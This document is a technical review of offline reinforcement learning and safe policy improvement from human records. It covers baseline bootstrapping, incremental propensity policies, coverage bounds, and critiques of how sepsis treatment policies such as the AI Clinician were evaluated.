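Incremental policies avoid poorly covered actions in a different way. They make each action somewhat more or less likely than it was under human practice, instead of fixing who gets treated. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of treatment by a number δ. If the propensity is p, the new probability of treatment is

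q = δp / (δp + 1 − p).

With δ = 1.5, the probability in the original hospital example rises from 50% to 60% in group A and from 1% to about 1.5% in group B. A propensity of exactly 0 or 1 does not change, so the policy copies people wherever they always do the same thing, without needing a separate coverage test.

It also keeps the importance weights small. With δ = 1.5, the weight of each treated patient in group B falls from 100 to about 1.49, and no patient's weight can exceed 1.5.

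The drawback is that the policy improves outcomes less than treating everyone would. Among 1,000 patients in group A, it treats 600 instead of 500, which raises expected recoveries from 550 to 560. Treating everyone would raise them to 600. Kennedy describes incremental effects as "more descriptive than prescriptive", since they show how outcomes would change if treatment became a little more common, but not who should get it.

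*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea to choose policies by letting δ depend on the patient. A system can then raise the odds of treatment for people who seem to benefit and lower them for others. The method also works with estimated propensities if the models of treatment and outcome improve fast enough as records accumulate, so it suits human data better than pessimism does.

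However, avoiding the overlap assumption does not make poorly covered actions safe. If δ is 99, the probability of treatment in group B rises from 1% to 50%, and each treated patient has a weight of 50. The effect can still be calculated in principle, but the estimate depends on the same ten patients. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues require δ to be bounded, but the bound can be large. A system that must stay near human practice would need an explicit limit on δ.

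Using the policy also requires estimating how likely doctors would have been to treat each new patient. If doctors never treat a certain kind of patient but the model estimates the propensity at 5%, a policy with δ = 1.5 will treat about 7% of them. The policy is guaranteed to leave such patients untreated only if the model estimates their propensity as zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested the approach in 100 simulations of 1,000 people each. In half of the population, the typical propensity was about 2%. Three standard methods did worst. Two of the three incremental methods did best, and the third, which relied on weighting alone, gave highly variable results.

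The researchers then used records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals and delivery networks. Because overlap was poor, they couldn't tell from the records how patients would have fared under the other option, so they simulated all the outcomes. The incremental methods again did consistently better than the standard ones. The test shows that these methods can handle a realistic pattern of treatment, but it gives no evidence about real diabetes drugs.

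### When an action is a piece of text

The methods so far assume a short list of actions. When the actions are written replies, almost every reply in the records occurs only once, and the propensity of any particular wording is close to zero. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups texts into a small number of types, each representing a general strategy. The new policy may choose only types whose propensity in the current state exceeds a threshold.

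The method draws candidate replies from the system that generated the original data until one has the chosen type. If no candidate matches within a set number of draws, it uses an ordinary reply from that system. With a threshold of 5%, finding a match takes at most 20 draws on average, and no reply can become more than 20 times as likely as before. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited draws, an improvement in the choice of types produces an equal improvement in the replies. In their experiments with language models, the method consistently improved on the original system.

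The proof requires querying the original system again for every new case. This is easy with a language model, but a doctor can't give 20 independent replies to the same patient. A model trained to imitate the doctor could, but the guarantee would then be about the model rather than the doctor.

### Abstaining, then testing on fresh records

Sawarni and colleagues' policy abstains where near-optimal policies disagree. To make it usable, they have it take the baseline's action in those cases, so it departs from the baseline only where the evidence clearly supports one action.

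They then test this combined policy on records they did not use to choose it, which guards against lucky estimates. If a rare drug with a 50% cure rate cures eight of its first ten patients by chance, it will still cure only about half of the next ten. They adopt the new policy only if the test's lower confidence bound on the improvement over the baseline is above zero.

If the first candidate fails, the method tries another that abstains more readily. The experiments used five levels of abstention. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the method divides the permitted error of 5% among the attempts and tests each candidate at 1%. If none passes, the baseline stays in place.

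In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the abstaining method adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives did, and its improvements were larger on average. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better. It picked the policy with the highest estimated value and tested it the same way on fresh records. When there are few records, holding some back for a test leaves little data for choosing a policy, and the abstaining method also splits the rest in two.

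The simulations kept every propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, and the researchers knew these values. The results therefore show that abstention controls errors when noise makes effects uncertain, but not how it performs when some actions are almost missing from the records. Even at an error rate of 5%, errors can add up if people use the method many times. If 100 hospitals each tested candidates that were all slightly worse than current practice, up to five hospitals could be expected to adopt one.

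### Improving takes less data than finding the best policy

A system that leaves most cases alone will rarely find the best possible policy, but *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) shows why it may still find an improvement on the current policy with far fewer records. The paper considers several types of patient and two treatments, and requires a method to answer only when it is confident.

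Identifying the best policy requires determining which treatment is better for each type. But the method can improve on giving everyone the same treatment if it finds only one type that clearly does better with the first treatment and one that clearly does better with the second. It can give the remaining types the default treatment.

Finding the best policy can take far more data than finding an improvement. Suppose there are ten types of patient. The treatment raises recovery by ten percentage points in one type, lowers it by ten in another, and has an effect of one point in the other eight. With a permitted error of 5%, the formulas of Bastani and colleagues require about 2,400 patients per type and treatment to find an improvement and about 240,000 to find the best policy, because the number of records needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

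If the effect is exactly zero for some type of patient, no amount of data is enough to identify the best policy with confidence. But both treatments are equally good for those patients, so it makes no difference which one the method chooses. Small effects also take a lot of data to settle, but a wrong choice matters least when the effect is small.

When the baseline is human practice instead of a single treatment for everyone, one clearly settled type should be enough, as group A was in the original example. The analysis assumes equal numbers of records for every type and treatment, so it does not directly address poor coverage. The same reasoning applies, though, because a method that does not have to settle every type can skip those with few records. Ignoring a small effect does little harm, but a type with few records can have an effect of any size, so the method may miss a large one.

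Telling whether any improvement exists is easier still, because weak evidence from many types can add up to a clear answer even if the evidence on each type is inconclusive. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one record of each treatment for each type is enough to show that some policy would be better. Finding such a policy takes many more records, at least for methods that always assign a treatment first to the types where it looks most beneficial. A system cannot change anything based only on knowing that an improvement exists, but that knowledge could justify running a trial.

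### Average gains and individual harm

The guarantees in all of this work concern a policy's average value. Zhao and colleagues point out that a policy with the best average may harm some disadvantaged groups. They suggest adding a constraint on the worst outcomes, such as requiring that the lowest tenth of outcomes not fall below a set level. This protects against some bad distributions of outcomes but does not show which individuals the policy harms.

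In group A, 50% of patients recover without the drug and 60% recover with it. The drug might save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might save 50% and harm 40% who would have recovered without it. The recovery rates are the same in both cases. Because each patient either gets the drug or does not, even a perfect randomised trial of unlimited size could not tell the two possibilities apart without further assumptions. A system that treats everyone in group A can therefore meet every guarantee about averages and still harm up to 40% of the patients.

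The proofs also assume there is no unmeasured confounding. Pessimism does not protect against such confounding, because its margin reflects only chance variation. Testing on held-out records does not help either, since those records contain the same bias.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, instead choose policies by their worst-case value. The analyst sets a limit on how much unrecorded factors could have changed the odds of treatment, and the worst case is the lowest value possible within that limit. In the earlier example, doctors treated 60% of sturdy patients and 40% of frail ones. Those rates differ from the overall rate of 50% by a factor of 1.5 in the odds, which was enough to account for group A's entire gain. If the analyst allows for a factor of 1.5 or more, there is no longer evidence for treating everyone in group A. The analyst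 cannot work out the right limit from the records, so someone who knows how the doctors decided whom to treat has to judge it.

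## Proofs and simulations for sequences of decisions

In a sequence of decisions, a system judges an action partly by the states it leads to. If the estimated value of a late state is too high by chance, every earlier action that leads there looks too good as well. Small errors also add up over many steps. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.95, the weights on all the steps add up to 20, so an error of 0.01 at every step can shift a policy's estimated value by 0.2.

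### Copying the baseline where records are few

Baseline bootstrapping, the method of Laroche and colleagues introduced earlier, works in four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the records.
2. Build a model of the environment from simple averages: for each pair, the average reward and the share of cases that moved to each next state.
3. Mark every pair with fewer than N visits, and fix the new policy's probability for that pair at the baseline's.
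4. Find the policy that does best in the model without changing the fixed probabilities. The program alternates between working out each action's value and moving the free probability in each state to the well-recorded action with the highest value, until nothing changes.

The table, adapted from an example by Laroche and colleagues, shows one round of this for a single state. The state has 100 visits and N is 25, so options 1 and 4 count as rare.

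| Option | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | Strict method | Looser variant | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Estimated average | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The strict method leaves both rare options unchanged, even option 1, which looks worst. The looser variant may take a rare option less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Laroche and colleagues could not prove the variant safe, but it did better than the strict method in most of their tests. A competent baseline tends to take good actions more often than bad ones, so its rare actions are usually poor and dropping them usually helps.

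### The bound and the number of visits it requires

For the strict method, Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)) − G.

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, V is the largest possible value of a policy, and G is the model's predicted improvement over the baseline. The true improvement is at least G minus the first term.

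For a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the logarithm is about 25.6 and the factor in front of the root is 80. N has to be about 33 million for the first term to be 0.1.

| Visits required per pair (N) | First term of the bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 328,000 | 1 |
| 33 million | 0.1 |

No policy in this problem can have a value above 1, so the guarantee is uninformative until N reaches several hundred thousand. Two factors make this number so large. The factor 2^S appears because the proof has to bound the error in a whole distribution over next states, for every pair at once. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for errors accumulating over the whole sequence.

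The theorem still improves on earlier work in one respect. An older result required every pair in the records to have enough visits, so a single rare action could make it inapplicable. Here the user chooses the minimum number of visits, N, and pairs with fewer visits only limit how much the policy can change.

### Tests with far smaller thresholds

The main experiment by Laroche and colleagues has the same 25 states and 4 actions. A program crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers set N between 5 and 100, hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a useful bound requires. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new records and looked at the average result across all runs and across the worst 1%.

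Ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy in the model, beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy. Its worst runs were terrible, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the program built its plans around the few that happened to turn out well.

Baseline bootstrapping came close to the best average. The worst 1% of runs with the looser variant stayed above the baseline, and the strict method failed slightly only with low N and records of ten journeys. A rival method that subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions matched the best average at one setting of the penalty, but had some catastrophic runs when records were few. With a slightly larger penalty, its policies no longer headed for the goal.

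Another competing method planned for the worst environment consistent with the records. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never reached the goal. Falling back on the baseline avoids this problem because the baseline policy already reaches the goal.

The researchers then generated random problems with baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, ordinary reinforcement learning was safe and did better on average, while baseline bootstrapping was too cautious with small datasets. With a baseline that had 90% of the possible advantage over random behaviour, only baseline bootstrapping was safe in the worst 1% of runs, though "safe" still allowed a small loss. Human experts are probably closer to the strong baseline, which favours baseline bootstrapping for the uses this restriction is meant for.

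The proof assumes that the baseline produced the records. When the researchers used records of random moves instead, the method still outperformed the competing methods, but it was not completely safe when N was 10 or less and there were 20 or fewer journeys.

These tests show that a threshold of 10 or 20 visits can work well in small simulated problems. Neither the tests nor the theorem establishes which threshold would work in a hospital. A user who picks N = 20 for a new problem is assuming that it resembles the simulated ones.

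### A budget for uncertainty

A fixed threshold treats 20 visits and 30 visits as entirely different. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. Each action has an error e that shrinks with the square root of its visits. In every state, the new policy π may differ from the baseline b only as far as

Σ e(a) × |π(a) − b(a)| ≤ ε,

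where the sum runs over all actions and ε is the budget. Changing the probability of a rare action uses up more of the budget than changing that of a common one.

The last column of the table shows this with e equal to 1/√visits and a budget of 0.092. The soft version raises option 4 from 20% to 40%, an increase the other two methods don't allow. Option 4 looks better than option 3 and has almost as many records.

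Nadjahi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The simpler one limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), provided that the new policy looks at least as good as the baseline in every state and comes from a single round of improvement. In the problem with 25 states, keeping the loss to at most 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005. If two actions have 10,000 visits each, the system may then move about 6 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Small changes like this need far less data than a complete switch, which still takes about 2.7 million visits to each action.

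The guarantee for repeated rounds requires uncertainty to grow very little from one step to the next. With γ = 0.95, the average error at the next decision can be at most about 5% larger than at the current one. Many real problems would break this condition. If an action leads equally often to four states, and nothing else leads to them, each state has a quarter as many visits as the action, so the error doubles.

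In the random problems with a strong baseline, the soft version beat the strict one both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The single-round version has a simpler guarantee, but it was no safer in practice and did worse with large datasets. As with the threshold, the version that worked best did not have the best proof.

### Estimating the baseline from human decisions

Both methods need the baseline's probability of choosing each action in each state, which nobody knows for a ward of doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from the records. If doctors chose a drug in 30 of 100 visits to a state, the estimated probability of choosing it there is 30%.

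This adds a second error term to the bound, and no choice of N can reduce that term. It depends on the number of complete trajectories, because decisions about the same patient are not independent. For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, keeping the second term to 0.1 requires about 25 million trajectories, and the total failure probability rises from 5% to 10%. Part of the proof also relies on an informal argument that using the same records twice can only help.

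The practical results are much better than the bound. Simão and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated helicopter that has to land near a target, with scores from −1 to 10. Position and speed vary continuously, so no state occurs twice. The program therefore counts visits to similar states, giving closer ones more weight, and the thresholds were weighted counts of 1 and 3. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets of each size. The "1 in 100" columns give the score that the worst 1% of runs fell below.

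| Policy | Average, 3,000 records | 1 in 100 | Average, 10,000 records | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Neural-network copy of the baseline | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| Strict method, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Strict method, copied baseline | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
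| Soft version, copied baseline | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Penalty for rare actions | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 records, the soft version with a copied baseline beat the true baseline in 99.6% of runs. With 3,000 records, it beat the baseline in only 76% of runs, and about one run in four did worse than the baseline. The penalty method did well on average with 10,000 records but badly in the worst case, which a guarantee against the baseline is meant to prevent.

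The copy alone scored well below the policy it imitated. A system that falls back on a learned imitation of people can therefore do worse than people even in cases where it is meant to act as they would. Leaving those cases to the doctors avoids that loss.

The baseline in these tests was a program with fixed probabilities. Real doctors differ from one another, change their habits and notice things that nobody writes down, so they would probably be harder to copy accurately.

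### When the best policy is covered

Baseline bootstrapping compares the new policy with the old one. Other results concern how close a system can get to the best policy. This depends on the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of how often a policy reaches the pair to how often the behaviour policy does.

Older proofs required this coefficient to be finite for every possible policy, so the records had to cover even absurd ones. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, need it only for the best policy. Their method uses pessimism at every step, estimating each action's long-term value and subtracting a margin that grows as visits become fewer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss relative to the best policy is at most about

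√(SC / ((1 − γ)⁵n)),

where C is the coefficient, S the number of states and n the number of records. The number of records needed is therefore proportional to C. A best policy with a coefficient of 40 takes 20 times as many records as one with a coefficient of 2.

The researchers also prove a lower limit on the loss that no method can beat in every problem. When C is clearly above 1, this limit and the upper bound differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the number of records needed. That factor is 400 when γ = 0.95, so the theory shows how the number of records needed grows with C but leaves the actual number quite uncertain.

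A coefficient of 1 means that people already follow the best policy. Near that point, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so 100 times as many records cut the loss by a factor of 100 instead of 10. In the simplest case, with one state and one decision, plain copying can beat pessimism. If people choose the best action more than half the time, the error of a system that always takes the most common action shrinks exponentially with the number of records. But the records don't show whether the most common action is the best one, so nobody can know in advance that this rule applies.

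If the coefficient is infinite, the best policy does something that never appears in the records, and the bound doesn't guarantee reaching that policy. Suppose the best plan includes an operation that no recorded patient had. The records would be the same if the operation cured everyone or killed everyone, so a system that relies on them will do badly in one of those cases, whether it recommends the operation or avoids it.

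However, as with single decisions, the proofs also work with any other policy in place of the best one, so a system can still get close to the best policy that the records cover.

The coefficient can also be infinite for a trivial reason. If the best policy reaches an unrecorded state once in 1,000 cases, the coefficient is infinite, but handling that state badly lowers the expected value by at most a thousandth of the largest possible value.

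### How common actions lead to unrecorded states

A system can take only common actions and still reach a situation that past behaviour doesn't cover. Suppose 300 patients each stay in hospital for three days. Doctors give each patient one dose of a strong drug, on the day that suits the patient best, and never give a second because it would strain the kidneys. A third of the patients get their dose on each day.

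A learning system that uses only the day and the current symptoms learns that patients feel better after the dose, whichever day they get it, so it recommends the drug on all three days.

| Day | Patients given the drug that day | Propensity | Patients given the drug on this day and all earlier days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/3 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 1/3 | 0 |

Every recommended action has a propensity of one third, well above the usual cut-off of 0.1. If the doctors' choices on different days had been independent, about 11 of the 300 patients would have had all three doses. But none had more than one, so the records contain no evidence of what three doses do to the kidneys.

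The test failed because the state left out the earlier doses. If the state includes them, a second dose has a visit count of zero, so baseline bootstrapping copies the doctors and withholds it. Counting visits to complete states therefore prevents this kind of drift, while limiting how unusual each action is prevents it only if the state includes everything relevant.

Even with a complete state, there are few records of unusual sequences of decisions. Suppose doctors raise a dose in 10% of cases each day, whatever happened before. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 would have a raise on the first day, 10 would have raises on the first two days and one would have raises on the first three. There is a 37% chance that nobody had all three. Every step passes a propensity cut-off of 0.1, but a rule requiring 100 records of the same decision in the same state would stop the system at the second raise.

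### Limiting states as well as actions

Visit counts stop working when many continuous measurements describe each patient. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a learned boundary around the combinations of state and action in the records. The method, OGSRL, then learns a model of how patients change under treatment. It looks for the policy with the highest reward in that model, while limiting how much time the policy spends outside the boundary.

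The boundary, called a guardian, covers states and actions together. An ordinary action that will probably lead to an unfamiliar condition in 12 hours therefore uses up part of the policy's allowance. Methods that only penalise unusual actions do not account for these later states. OGSRL also accepts separate safety limits based on medical knowledge, which matter because a treatment can be common in the records and still be harmful.

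Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy within the limit stays inside the recorded region for a chosen number of steps. But the numbers in the proof are of little practical use. For one reasonable choice of settings, the preprint's formula requires only 13 records to learn the boundary, which is implausibly few for patients described by 13 measurements and two drug doses. The bound on errors in the patient model is too large. Halving the range over which the model treats patients as similar multiplies one error term by about 16,000.

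The researchers tested the method on records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose how much intravenous fluid and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure to give. The reward was higher when a standard organ failure score was lower. The safety limits applied to blood oxygen and urine output.

| Policy | Average total reward | Estimated mortality |
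|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | 73.5 | 6.3% |
| Penalty on unusual actions | 93.3 | 4.9% |
| The same, with guardian | 110.3 | 5.5% |
| Patient model, no safety limits | 7.4 | not available |
| The same, with guardian | 112.3 | 2.3% |
| Patient model, with safety limits | 7.7 | not available |
| The same, with guardian (full OGSRL) | 111.0 | 1.4% |

The guardian made the largest difference to the policies trained in the patient model. Without it, their rewards collapsed and they almost never agreed with the clinicians, whereas the full method, which includes the guardian, agreed with the clinicians about 55% of the time. Plots of the states each policy reached show that policies with the guardian stayed close to the recorded patients, while those without it moved far away, even when they were trained to avoid unusual actions.

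This is good evidence that limiting actions alone does not prevent drift and that limiting states helps. The evidence that OGSRL would cut mortality by 78% is much weaker, because no patient received its recommendations. The two measures of success also don't always improve together. Adding the guardian to the method that penalises unusual actions raised the reward but also raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%. The tests set the boundary in a simpler way than the proof does, so the proof's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

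### When a neural network estimates the values

When there are too many states to list, systems use a neural network or another function to estimate how good each action is. Ideally, the number of records needed would then depend on the complexity of the function instead of the number of states. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that good coverage of the best policy is not enough to ensure this.

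Their counterexample can be retold using hospital referrals. A doctor chooses between two referral routes, each of which sends patients to one of a great many wards. One route leads only to type B wards, where the usual treatment works, and also has a slightly better immediate result. The other leads only to type A wards, where the usual treatment does worse and one of two untried treatments would work perfectly. The best policy is to choose the route to type B and then give the usual treatment.

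Coverage is excellent, since the coefficient for this policy is at most 2. The system also has a list of only four candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. But every candidate gives all the wards the same value, because the values are calculated as if later choices will be perfect, and a doctor who knew which untried treatment works could do equally well in either type. The system lacks that information, so type A is worse for it.

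To act well, the system must learn which route leads to type B. The records contain separate steps, some from a route to a ward and others from a ward to its type. To link them, the system needs to see the same ward in both kinds of record. With a million wards, this takes about a thousand records of each kind, and the number needed grows with the square root of the number of wards. The system could instead detect the difference in immediate results, but detecting a difference of one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 records. If the states are images or long medical histories, their number has no practical limit, and the difference in immediate results can be arbitrarily small.

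Recording complete trajectories would solve this short example, but Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for longer sequences even with complete trajectories. The number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps until one of the other two limits applies instead.

They also identify conditions that remove the problem if the values themselves can be estimated well. One is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions in every state. Another is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which makes the best choice less sensitive to small errors. With this penalty, halving the error takes about four times as many records, compared with 16 times in the best earlier result. However, the penalty changes the goal, so the system approaches the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference, which may earn much less reward than the best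 policy.

The counterexample is contrived, and practical problems may rarely look like it. But it shows that a system is not necessarily safe just because the records cover the best policy and the network can represent the right values. Nadjahi and colleagues similarly concede that baseline bootstrapping has no guarantee with neural networks, even though it did well in the helicopter tests.

Methods that keep a policy close to recorded actions can also magnify a network's errors. A common technique imitates the recorded actions but weights each one by an exponential function of its estimated advantage. A typical weight is exp(advantage/0.1), so overestimating an action's advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 148. A few such errors can dominate what the policy learns, even though it imitates only recorded actions.

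*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids the exponential weights. The method also estimates whether a state is feasible, meaning that some policy could avoid every future violation of a safety limit from there. It aims for reward in feasible states and fewer violations in infeasible ones, while staying near the recorded actions in both. It met the limits on all the tasks tested in a standard benchmark.

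The feasibility estimate also has a coverage problem, because the method learns which states are dangerous from recorded violations. If careful people produced the records and never broke a limit, the method would classify every recorded state as feasible, including those where a single mistake would lead to disaster.

### Hidden information

These guarantees all assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends baseline bootstrapping to problems where this assumption fails. The method treats a summary of the recent past as part of the state and then counts visits as before.

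The guarantee needs two further assumptions. A limited stretch of history has to be enough to predict what happens next, and the records have to include any past information the behaviour policy used. Maintenance records from a fixed inspection schedule can meet the second condition, because the schedule shows what each decision depended on. Doctors' notes rarely meet it, because a doctor may act on an unrecorded conversation from last week or on how a patient looked in the corridor.

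A longer memory also leaves fewer records for each state. With 25 possible observations and a memory of the last two, the problem grows from 25 states to as many as 16,900. With four actions, recording 100 visits to every state-action pair would then take about 6.8 million decisions instead of 10,000. In tests on three standard problems, the method reliably improved on the behaviour policy, even where a limited memory was not strictly enough.

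If the hidden information causes confounding, a longer memory may not remove it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the conditions for drawing causal conclusions from recorded decisions. One of them, sequential exchangeability, extends the earlier independence requirement to every decision in the sequence, so one unrecorded reason for a decision at any step can violate it.

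Visit counts cannot reveal such a failure. In the earlier example of sturdy and frail patients, baseline bootstrapping would give everyone the useless drug even with 33 million visits to each pair.

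## What medical records show

With medical records, researchers can only estimate how well a new policy would do, because nobody treated those patients under it. In a simulation, they can run the policy and check the estimate. The propensities are also estimates, and unmeasured confounding is always possible.

### The AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI Clinician, a 2018 program, recommends a dose of each every four hours. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from intensive care data.

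The developers trained it on 13,666 of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. They described each patient at each step by 48 variables and clustered these descriptions into 750 states. For each of the two drugs, they allowed no dose or one of four dose levels, giving 25 combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not.

The developers also limited the system to doses that clinicians gave fairly often, and discarded transitions (moves from one state to another after a given dose) that occurred fewer than five times. They call this a sensible way to make a system safer when a bad policy could hurt people.

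Five is a low threshold, the lowest that Laroche and colleagues tried in their simulated grid. Their system also copied the baseline for every rare action, but the AI Clinician picks whichever permitted dose looks best, with no allowance for uncertainty. There are 18,750 pairs of state and dose, and the training patients had at most 18 four-hour steps each, so a pair has at most 13 records on average. Many have far fewer, because clinicians mostly use a few of the 25 dose combinations.

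About 19% of the patients died within 90 days. If a dose makes no difference, five patients who receive it will all survive about 35% of the time, so the dose with the best results may look best only by chance, like the hospital's rare drugs earlier. The AI Clinician scores a dose by the states that patients move to next instead of by counting deaths directly, but five moves can also look good by chance.

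### A gain that looks too large

The developers built 500 versions of the system and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on patients they had held back. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, which guards against choosing a version that did well in Boston only by chance. They estimated the AI policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% under the AI policy.

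A value of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The reward comes at the end of a patient's records, and the developers discounted it by 1% per step, so a survivor with a full 72 hours of records contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84.3. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died, which by this calculation gives an average of 56.6, close to the clinicians' 56.9. Better doses of two drugs are unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths. More probably, a few patients who survived had nearly all the weight in the average.

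The weighting method helps explain this. The developers evaluated a policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 combinations, so that patients whose treatment did not always match the recommendations would not get a weight of zero. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended dose 30% of the time and a particular other dose 10% of the time. Receiving the recommended dose multiplies a patient's weight by 3.3, and receiving the other dose multiplies it by about 0.004, so one mismatch makes a patient count about 800 times less than a match would. Every patient stays in the calculation, but those whose treatment always matched still dominate it.

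The result also depended on how the developers modelled the clinicians' behaviour. They re-evaluated the same AI policy with 500 different models of that behaviour. The lower confidence bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the clinicians in 66.4% of these evaluations, so the advantage was unclear in about a third of them.

The developers also cited as evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the doses diverged. This could happen even if the recommendations were useless, provided that doctors and the program agreed more often on patients who were less ill. Suppose 700 patients are stable and 5% of them die, while another 300 are in shock and 40% of them die. Doctors and the program agree on 90% of the stable patients, usually on giving no vasopressor, but on only 30% of those in shock. Mortality is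 then 9% where they agree and 31% where they don't, even though following the recommendations helps nobody.

### Replies from critics

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, criticises the evaluations of the AI Clinician and two later systems for relying on weighting or matching alone. None of the three papers reports an evaluation that models outcomes, or a check on whether the apparent gain comes from differences in how ill the patients were. Rhee also finds that none reports an effective sample size, which would have shown how few patients the estimates depend on.

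Other researchers have questioned the four-hour steps, because a single step can combine a fall in a patient's blood pressure with the doctor's response to it. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Results varied with the learning method, but policies with steps of one or two hours did best overall and were the most stable. However, shorter steps reduce coverage. Three days contain 72 one-hour decisions instead of 18 four-hour ones, so far fewer patients match a policy from start to finish.

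Common doses can still be harmful. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment for a separate safety assessment of the AI Clinician.

Doctors can overrule the system, but seeing its advice still influences their judgment. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each. Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw none. More experienced doctors were no less influenced, and adding a simple explanation made little difference. The cases were written, so doctors could not watch how a patient responded. If advice has the same influence on a ward,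 later records will partly reflect the system's advice, making them weaker evidence of what doctors would do without it.

### How few patients the estimates depend on

When researchers do report effective sample sizes for policies of this kind, the numbers are tiny. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues on dosing dexmedetomidine, a sedative, to prevent delirium. That study's estimate had an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

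Pei and colleagues' sepsis system has a similar problem. A language model trained on clinicians' choices assigns a probability to each of 25 dose combinations. The system draws eight suggestions from this model, and a separate model picks the one with the best expected outcome. For 500 held-back patients, the researchers estimated the system's value at 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.67 for clinicians. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.09 to 0.30, but the effective sample size was only 1.9.

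An interval that narrow seems impossible with an effective sample size of two patients. The estimate combines the weighted records with a model of outcomes, and the researchers kept that model fixed when they calculated the interval. The interval therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about whether the model is right. For one comparison policy, the same method gave a value of 1.14, although the highest possible value is 1.

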